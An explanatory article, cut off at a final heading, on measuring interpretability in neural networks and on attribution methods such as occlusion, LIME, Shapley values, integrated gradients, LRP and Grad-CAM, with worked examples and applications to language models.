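# Measuring interpretability and extracting explanations from end-to-end neural networks, for diagnosis and robustness

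## What has to be explained, and what can be measured

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Interpretability research studies how to find out why a network gives the answers it does, and how to check whether that explanation is right. Engineers mostly want this for diagnosis (finding out what a network relies on, ideally before it fails) and robustness (keeping it accurate when conditions change). Both are difficult when a single network learns a whole task at once, as in image classifiers, some driving systems and the language models behind chatbots.

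### Networks trained end to end

Engineers used to build recognition and control systems in stages. A driving program might have one module to find the lane markings, another to estimate the car's position and a third to choose the steering angle, and an engineer could inspect each module's output. An end-to-end model replaces these stages with one network, trained as a whole to turn raw input, such as pixels or text, into final output, such as a label, a steering angle or the next word.

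A neural network computes its output through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of network, each layer takes the list of numbers *h* from the layer before and computes σ(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are weights and σ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A unit is a single neuron (one position in that list) or, in an image network, a channel, which holds a grid of activations. During training, a program feeds the network examples with known answers, computes a single number (the loss) that grows as the outputs get worse, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The same calculus gives the gradient of an output score *f* with respect to the input,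 whose entry ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as pixel *x*ᵢ changes. Many explanation methods start from this gradient.

End-to-end training doesn't require the middle layers to compute anything that people have a word for. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) suggest that this freedom is one reason networks settle on overly simple features that work only for a particular data set. It also means that a network can be a black box, a model whose reasons for an output nobody can read off directly, even with access to all its weights.

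### Why a good test score settles so little

Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test score measures how often the network is right about examples it was not trained on. But both parts come from the same source, so a cue that happens to occur with the right answer in one part will also occur with it in the other.

Geirhos and colleagues showed the effect with a small made-up data set of pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Tests on similar pictures can't show which rule a network has learned. A plain three-layer network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the shapes appeared in other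 places. Position was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The choice of network also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned this shortcut.

Shortcuts of this kind arise when the data are compatible with more than one solution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to expose this problem by deliberately training several models that are about equally accurate on familiar data but behave differently on other data. The more such models one can train, the less the data constrain the solution. Accuracy on familiar data is then a poor basis for choosing among them. A good score on one unfamiliar data set isn't a reliable basis either, since it may be due to chance. Additional test sets help, but each covers only the changes that somebody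 thought of.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that not every system needs explanations. People accept machines that sort mail by postal code without explanations because the problem is well studied and the system has worked well in practice. Explanations are needed when people cannot write down everything they want from a system or list every situation in which it might fail.

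### What an investigator can see

Investigators with query access can only send inputs to a model and look at its outputs, while those with internal access can also read its activations, gradients and weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out which techniques each kind of access allows. With queries alone, an investigator can run test sets and search for inputs that cause failures, by hand or by automated trial and error. Searches guided by gradients, studies of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning (training the model further to see what it can be made to do) require more access. Some access falls between the two, such as when a company discloses the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. Investigators may also need information about the training data to trace a fault to its origin.

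Casper and colleagues object to relying on queries because the findings depend on which inputs the investigator happened to try. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of the most advanced models still often had only query access, plus the model's written reasoning in some cases, and had days rather than weeks for the work. With only this access, evaluators cannot use most of the methods that work on activations or gradients.

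Explanations also differ in how much they cover. An applicant refused a loan wants to know the reasons for that one decision (a local explanation), while a regulator looking for discrimination wants to know what the model does in general (a global explanation). Combining local explanations does not necessarily produce a global one. Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a map of the pixels that mattered for one image may look quite different after a change to a single pixel. One such map can raise the suspicion that the model relies on a shortcut, but to confirm it, an investigator has to show that the model uses the same cue across many inputs.

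Most methods in this field are post hoc, meaning that they extract explanations from a model after its training. The alternative is to design a model that people can read from the start, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that such a model still needs checking. Attention, for example, is the part of a language model that sets how strongly each word draws on the others. Researchers considered it inherently readable until several studies cast doubt on that.

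### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually does, while plausibility is how right it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a second program, trained on justifications written by people, that attaches a text to each of the model's outputs. The texts will sound sensible because the training rewarded that, but nothing ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation to be possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

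Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an image that a network labels "bird" and a heat map of the regions that supposedly determined the label. If the map highlights something odd, it may be faithful to a flawed network, or the network may be sound and the map wrong. A map that highlights the bird may also be unfaithful, because the network may have relied on the background instead.

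Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore saw little use in the many papers that refuted methods by counterexample. They wanted researchers to establish how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. This has turned out to be hard. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, researchers still depend on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and give results that vary by task and model.

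### Three quantities with one name

Researchers who say they have measured interpretability may mean any of three things. They may have measured how readable a model's parts are, for example by counting the units that respond to something people can name. They may instead have measured how faithful an explanation is, or how much it helps a person do a task.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, insist on separating the model from the explanation method and on checking the method first, since an unfaithful method reveals nothing about the model. One way they suggest to compare models is to apply a trustworthy method to each and see whose highlighted regions agree better with regions that people have marked. This seems questionable as a measure of readability. If a faithful map shows that a network recognises cows by the grass, the network is easy to understand,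 even though it relies on the wrong evidence.

A high score on one of the three quantities does not imply a high score on another. A printout of every weight is completely faithful but helps nobody. A unit may respond only to dogs and still have hardly any influence on the output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that is useful but unfaithful. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

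### Who does the judging

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if its workings can be explained to a person in terms they understand. They complained that researchers mostly assumed they would know interpretability when they saw it, and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which experts use the explanations in their real work. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the explanations, and the experimenter records whether they catch more errors. An important comparison is with explanations written by people, which show how much a good explanation can help.

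Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but gives them a simpler task, so that lay participants can take part and the experiment costs less. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what change to the input would produce a different output. The prediction task measures simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict what the model does, whether or not the model's output is correct.

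Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces human participants with a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of features an explanation mentions. It is cheap and repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something people need. They left open which proxies suit which applications.

Few researchers have done those experiments. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. This figure is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and so missed any paper that mentioned its user study only in the main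 text. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 conference papers that found user evaluations in one paper out of five. Of the 128 studies, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable.

### One word for several aims

Lipton objects that "interpretability" has no single meaning. If so, a better experiment will not measure it. Lipton found that authors wanted interpretable models for at least five reasons: to trust them, to learn about causes in the world, to know whether they will work in new conditions, to get useful information for a human decision, and to check that they are fair. These aims can have different requirements. For example, sufficient accuracy justifies trust without an explanation when trust means confidence that a model will perform well, but not when it means confidence that the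 model treats people fairly.

The properties said to make a model interpretable are just as varied. A person might be able to work through the entire calculation, understand each part of it, or only get a helpful account afterwards. The common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true in only some of these senses, because no one can grasp a linear model with thousands of engineered inputs. Lipton concluded that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should say which meaning they are using, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its purpose and show that it serves that purpose.

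*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) turned this demand into a working rule by comparing explanation methods with medical instruments. An X-ray shows a fracture and a heart monitor shows an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a doctor a general understanding of the patient's health. Similarly, an engineer should ask a specific question about a model rather than trying to debug it in general. For example, the engineer might ask whether the model reports a tennis racket because it has detected the racket or because there is a person in the picture. An experimenter can then test whether a given explanation method can distinguish these two cases.

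### What the reviews counted

*Unifying VXAI*, a review by Dembinsky and colleagues, covers measures of explanations that need no human participants. The reviewers went through 1,459 articles, screened 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a measure or a variant of one. They listed more than 400 measures and merged them into 41 groups. Eighteen groups are meant to assess faithfulness directly (the reviewers call it fidelity), three more do so in part, and twelve concern plausibility. The reviewers found only two groups that had already been applied to explanations in ordinary language. Few measures come with a threshold for a good score, and researchers have not agreed on how to combine several scores into one.

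The most popular approach, with 119 sources, compares explanations with a data set for which the right explanation is supposedly known. When human annotators supplied that explanation, the score tends to reflect how plausible the explanation being tested seems to people. Artificial data only partly avoid this problem. Every cue in the pictures of stars and moons was known in advance, but it still took an experiment to find out which one the network had learned.

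Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) compared eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found the same name used for different measures and different names used for the same property. They propose that anyone who introduces a measure fill in a standard form that covers, among other things, how a method could score well without being any better. They concede that the form cannot settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same thing as "fidelity" in another.

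Goel and Weber (2026) found in *Measuring Interpretability* that all the approaches they reviewed quantify something associated with interpretability rather than interpretability itself. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of software that adapts itself while running, found no common standard, with researchers choosing whatever measure seemed sensible for their own case. Without agreed thresholds, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several measures and comparing each score with that of a random or naive explanation. This comparison can identify failures without a threshold, such as a heat map that scores no better than random highlighting.

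## Attributing an output to parts of the input

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much that part contributed to one output. For an image, the parts are usually pixels or patches, and their scores form a heat map. For a text, they are words or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Most methods compare the actual input with one in which some part is missing. Few networks can run with a gap in their input, so the investigator has to pick a neutral value, called the baseline, to replace the missing part, such as black for a pixel.

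The function *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) is simple enough to compare the methods by hand. Its output equals the sum of the two inputs, up to a maximum of 1. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The inputs could stand for a cat's ears and whiskers, either of which is enough for a network to output "cat". *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a tiny network of this kind to show how several popular methods fail.

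### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, needs only query access. The investigator covers one patch of an image, runs the network again and records how far the score drops:

*R*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with part *i* at its baseline value)

Repeating this for every patch produces a heat map. A detailed map takes a lot of computation, because each patch requires another run of the network. Covering a patch also creates an artificial image, so some of the drop may come from the grey square itself rather than from the loss of what it covers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) mentions one remedy, filling the hole with content from a generative model.

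In the example, both scores are 0, because setting *x*₁ to 0 leaves *f*(0, 1) = 1, and the same happens with *x*₂. The output is saturated, meaning that either input alone is enough to produce it. The scores correctly measure the effect of removing one input while the other remains, but a reader who took them for a full account would conclude that ears and whiskers play no part in recognising the cat.

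### Fitting a simple model nearby

To see what parts do in combination, an investigator has to remove several at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method for this called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which also needs only query access. The user first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. LIME then creates thousands of variants of the input by removing random sets of parts, and runs the model on each. Each variant *z* gets a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original *x*:

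π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls. Finally, LIME selects a small number of parts and fits a linear model *g* to the results. The attribution consists of the coefficients of *g* that minimise the weighted squared error Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².

The user's choice of σ partly determines the result. In the example, *f* is 0 when both inputs are missing and 1 for the other three variants. If each variant occurs equally often, *D*² is the number of missing inputs and *g* includes a constant, then each coefficient is *q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* = exp(−1/σ²). This is close to 0.5 for a very large σ and about 0.27 for σ = 1. For a very small σ it is almost 0, because the variant with both inputs missing has almost no weight.

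Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One explanation showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

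They also described cases where LIME cannot work. If a model labels photographs as retro because of their sepia tint, no selection of patches will explain the label. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well, although the size of the error can at least alert the user. Random sampling also adds some noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this and other sources of uncertainty in fitting the linear model.

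### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. For a model with *n* input parts, let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the parts in the set *S* are present. The score of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. An equivalent procedure is to start from the baseline, add the parts one by one in a random order, note how much the output rises with each, and average over all possible orders. In the example, whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each receives 0.5.

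Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these values into wide use under the name SHAP. They considered all methods that approximate a model's output by adding up one score for each part present, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties. The scores add up exactly to the output, a missing part scores zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes more. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee this, but Lundberg and Lee found weights that do. A variant with *s* of its *n* parts present must have the weight

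(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) · *s* · (*n* − *s*)]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* parts out of *n*. This weight is infinite for the complete input and for the baseline, which forces the linear model to match *f* exactly at both. In the example, the two coefficients must then add up to 1, so each is 0.5 and no σ remains to be chosen.

The main difficulty is that an exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the parts, and 30 image patches already have more than a billion subsets. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee's regression method, Kernel SHAP, needs fewer runs than older sampling methods for similar accuracy, but estimating values for individual pixels is still impractical. Even adding the pixels of a 100-by-100 image one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs.

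Shapley values also depend on what "missing" means. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the model's average output given the parts that are present. Since this is hard to compute, they usually treat the inputs as independent and fill in the missing ones from other examples. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two definitions agree only if the inputs are independent. When they aren't, a program that explains a loan decision might combine one applicant's income with another's rent and query the model about an applicant who is very unlikely to exist.

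### Gradients along a path

With internal access, a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all pixels. Some programs use its entries as scores, and others multiply each entry by the pixel's value, treating the entry like a coefficient in a linear model. In the example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ is 2, well past the point where *f* becomes flat, so both gradients are 0. The zeros are correct in that a small change in either input has no effect, but they don't account for the output's rise from 0 to 1.

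Gradients in deep networks are noisy. Samek and colleagues gave a network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did, so a heat map based on the gradient would flicker while the prediction stayed nearly the same.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by adding up gradients along the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

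*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example, the line runs through the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the inputs sum to 1, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5 for each input.

A computer approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With only five steps (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the example gives 0.4 for each input instead of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually reduced the error to within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

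Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the two inputs play identical roles, but they often differ. Integrated gradients measure each input's contribution along a single path from the baseline, while Shapley values average over many paths on which each input jumps to its full value in one step. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at the input (1, 3), again with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line between these points, *x*₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients give it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

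### Completeness and the baseline

A method satisfies the completeness axiom if its scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σ *a*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. Comparing the sum of the scores with that change also checks the calculation. The five-step approximation above adds up to 0.8 instead of 1, so it needs more steps. Shapley values satisfy the axiom too, with *v* in place of *f*. Occlusion and plain gradients do not, since their scores in the example add up to 0 while the output rose by 1. However, completeness constrains only the total, so scores of 1 and 0 would satisfy it in the example just as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

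The scores also change with the baseline, even when the model and input stay the same. In the example, the output at a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) is already 1, so there is no difference to divide and both methods give 0 to each input. At a baseline of (0.5, 0), the output is 0.5. Integrated gradients then give 1/6 to *x*₁ and 1/3 to *x*₂, whereas Shapley values give 1/4 to each.

In image recognition, people often use a black image as the baseline. The factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) is then 0 for every black pixel, so the black parts of an object get a score of zero, however much the network relies on them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, and accept both black images and random noise. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they obtained sensible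 results by using several shuffled copies of each sequence as baselines and averaging the resulting scores.

Further axioms can single out one attribution method as correct, but only for people who accept those axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved four versions of the claim under different sets of axioms. Shapley values have a uniqueness proof as well. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report theirs along with the heat map. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations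 of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score, calls it relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below, repeating this until it reaches the input. Each unit passes on as much relevance as it received, much as the current flowing into a junction of wires must flow out again. One common rule gives unit *j* the relevance

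*R*ⱼ = Σₖ [*a*ⱼ(*w*ⱼₖ + γ*w*⁺ⱼₖ) / Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*w*ᵢₖ + γ*w*⁺ᵢₖ)] · *R*ₖ

Here *a*ⱼ is the unit's activation, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight from that unit to unit *k* in the layer above, and *w*⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A larger γ favours units that increase the output. The sum in the denominator includes the bias, a constant that the network adds, so some relevance may be assigned to the bias rather than to the input.

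Speed is a major advantage of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). On the image classifier VGG-16, Samek and colleagues produced 204 explanations per second with LRP, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion. But LRP needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer.

The result can also depend on how the network computes its function. One network might compute the example as 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Another might compute ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which gives the same output for all non-negative inputs. At (1, 1), the hidden unit of the first network is 0, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1. In the second network, the rule with γ = 0.5 gives 3/8 to each input and 1/4 to the bias. Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences undesirable, because training may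 arrive at either version by chance. Integrated gradients give each input 0.5 in both networks.

With γ = 0, LRP assigns zero relevance to the inputs in both networks. This fits Shrikumar and colleagues' finding that the original LRP rules are equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to multiplying the gradient by the input. Their method, DeepLIFT, passes back the difference between each unit's activation and its activation at a reference input. With (0, 0) as the reference, it assigns 0.5 to each input in the first network.

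### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took a different approach for convolutional networks and stopped at the last convolutional layer instead of going all the way back to the pixels. They expected its channels to respond to meaningful things such as object parts while still keeping track of where in the image those parts are. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score *y* over all *Z* positions in channel *k*, whose grid of activations is *A*ᵏ. It then uses these averages to combine the channels into one map:

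*c*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ  and  map = ReLU(Σₖ *c*ₖ*A*ᵏ)

The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question.

For a picture of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM highlighted whichever animal the user asked about, while earlier gradient-based maps looked almost the same for both. Its maps resembled those from occlusion but took far less computation. They are coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper. Selvaraju and colleagues note that such a map can locate a cat but does not make clear why the network called it a tiger cat. Grad-CAM also lacks the completeness property and is still affected by saturation. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ were the activations of two channels, both average gradients would be 0 and the map would be blank.

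### What complete attributions cannot settle

For a second function, *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores as for *f*, 0.5 and 0.5, at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). But if *x*₁ falls to 0.9, *g* falls to 0.95 while *f* stays at 1, so the scores alone are not enough to predict how the output will change.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) generalizes this kind of ambiguity in a theorem about attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each model. The paper proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Neural networks easily meet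 this richness condition.

For a model with a single input, completeness requires the score to equal *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), whatever the model does between *x*′ and *x*. A flexible enough model can have the same value at *x* whether it is rising, falling or level there, so the score contains no information about the slope at *x*.

The theorem applies to several common uses of attributions. People use them to predict whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower the output, and to find recourse, such as a change that would get a rejected loan applicant accepted. People also use them to search for shortcuts, but neither a high score nor a score near zero reliably shows whether the model depends on a cue.

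This worst-case result does not show that attributions mislead for every trained network. A user who knows more about the model, for instance that it is nearly linear, can infer more from them, but knowing only that it is a neural network does not guarantee that the attributions won't mislead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a concrete question and answering it by running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. For example, an investigator can test whether a slightly smaller *x*₁ would change the output by reducing *x*₁ and running the model again. Their results show that this approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. It also needs only query access, and the investigator knows what the answer means.

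*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) attributes the problem to requiring one score per feature. It proves that such scores fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. In the example, removing *x*₁ and *x*₂ together lowers both *f* and *g* by 1, but removing only one of them lowers *g* by 0.5 and leaves *f* unchanged. The results of all three removals distinguish the two functions, whereas the individual feature scores don't, because they are 0.5 and 0.5 for both.

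### Attribution for language models

Unlike a classifier, which produces one output for each input, a language model generates one token at a time, and each output token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that "which tokens explain the output?" can therefore mean several different questions. Take a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens can receive a score, "Le chien est" gets most of the credit for "noir", since those words make an adjective likely. If the earlier French words are held fixed and only the prompt can receive a score, the credit goes mainly to "black". One can also ask how the prompt influenced the whole French sentence.

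Nguyen used integrated gradients to measure attribution on 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive a score, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. An engineer investigating a false statement in a summary might conclude from such a result that the model made the statement up without help from the source document. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, because the calculation did not measure how the document led to the false statement. The document may also have contributed indirectly, by influencing earlier generated tokens that then influenced later ones. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), several recent methods explicitly trace influence through generated tokens.

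Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images. Sundararajan and colleagues represented a missing word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the word inside the network, with zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary language models never learned to treat zeros as missing information. It applies integrated gradients to a model that learned to write by filling in masked tokens, so the mask, which appeared constantly in training, can serve as the baseline. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed replacement by comparing the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when the token being assessed could be anything in the vocabulary.

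Completeness can also fail in language models that consist of many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The choice of experts can change abruptly along the path from baseline to input, and gradients do not capture the jump. Nguyen found that integrated gradients then summed to a total far from the correct one, and that holding the choice of experts fixed reduced the error substantially.

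Language models pose a further problem for Shapley values. They may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the value of a set of tokens is not fixed. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares several ways to handle this. Storing the first answer for each set and reusing it preserves the Shapley properties and saves time. Averaging over repeated answers makes the scores more stable, but they may no longer add up correctly. Considering only a sliding window of the text is even faster, but it no longer guarantees the Shapley properties. All of these methods require a great deal of computation for models that reason at length before they answer.

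*TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact Shapley values without sampling, but it does so for a substitute model that finds the stored passages most similar to the current text. It identified the sources of an answer 11 to 23% more accurately than earlier methods on two data sets. This is useful for checking citations, but the values may not reflect how the language model arrived at its answer.

LRP suits long texts because it needs only one backward pass. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain operations such as attention that the rule for weighted sums does not cover. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes AttnLRP, a version with special rules for these operations. The best rules may differ between networks. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a study of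 transformers that analyse gene activity, chose the combination of rules for each network by testing which gave the most faithful scores. A high score on that test is weaker evidence for the method, since the rules were picked to do well on it.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and Bastian (2026) criticise methods that treat the model as locally linear. They add second derivatives, which capture how the gradient itself changes, and measure how much information the model loses when a token is masked. They report more faithful scores than existing methods on several models. Second derivatives do not help with saturation, though, because they are also 0 where a function is flat, as *f* is at (1, 1).

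Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to mistakes on standard benchmarks, including tasks with an average input of more than 12,000 tokens. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the wrong token and a better one, which cancels out whatever favours both equally. This required finding the exact token where the answer first went wrong and a replacement that steered the model back toward a correct answer. They found such a pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics, but only 17 to 21% in the other three benchmarks. Even among these cases, the attributions were informative for some failures and not for others.

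## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Nobody can tell which of several conflicting heat maps is faithful just by looking at them, so most tests of faithfulness change the input and measure how the model's output changes. If an attribution identifies the pixels or words that mattered, removing them should affect the output more than removing others. Another kind of test changes the model instead and checks whether the explanation changes too.

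### Removing parts and keeping parts

To compute a deletion score, an investigator ranks the pixels by their attributions, replaces the highest-ranked ones with the baseline in several steps, and records the probability *p* that the network assigns to its original answer. Insertion works in the other direction. It starts from an image that consists only of the baseline and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Both scores are averages over the fraction *q* of the image that is missing at each step:

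deletion = average of *p*(*x* with the top fraction *q* at baseline)

insertion = average of *p*(*x* with the bottom fraction *q* at baseline)

A faithful ranking should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both depend only on the order of the pixels, so a method can get the size of every attribution wrong without affecting either score.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two related measures in *ERASER* (2019), a collection of data sets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. The measures apply to a rationale *R*, a set of words that supposedly explains the output:

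sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *R* removed)

A rationale *R* should have low sufficiency, because its words alone should keep the output where it was, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them should make the output fall. A rationale that contains the whole text scores perfectly on both, so only rationales of similar length can be compared fairly.

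A rationale can score perfectly on one measure and as badly as possible on the other. Suppose the function is again *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), with input (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) and a rationale that names only *x*₁. Keeping *x*₁ alone leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. Removing *x*₁ also leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible score. Both scores are correct, because *x*₁ is enough for the output but not necessary. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₁ is necessary but not enough, so the same rationale gets the best possible score on comprehensiveness and the worst on sufficiency.

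Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues from 2019, also takes the size of the attributions into account. It treats them as a forecast of how far the output will fall when the investigator subtracts an amount *I*ᵢ from each input, and averages the squared error over many random choices of *I*:

infidelity = E[(Σ *a*ᵢ*I*ᵢ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²]

The result depends on how the investigator chooses *I*. If each trial removes one of the first function's two inputs, the output never falls, so occlusion's scores of 0 and 0 have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 have an infidelity of 0.25. If each trial removes both inputs, the output always falls by 1, so the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and occlusion's scores have an infidelity of 1.

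### Randomising the weights

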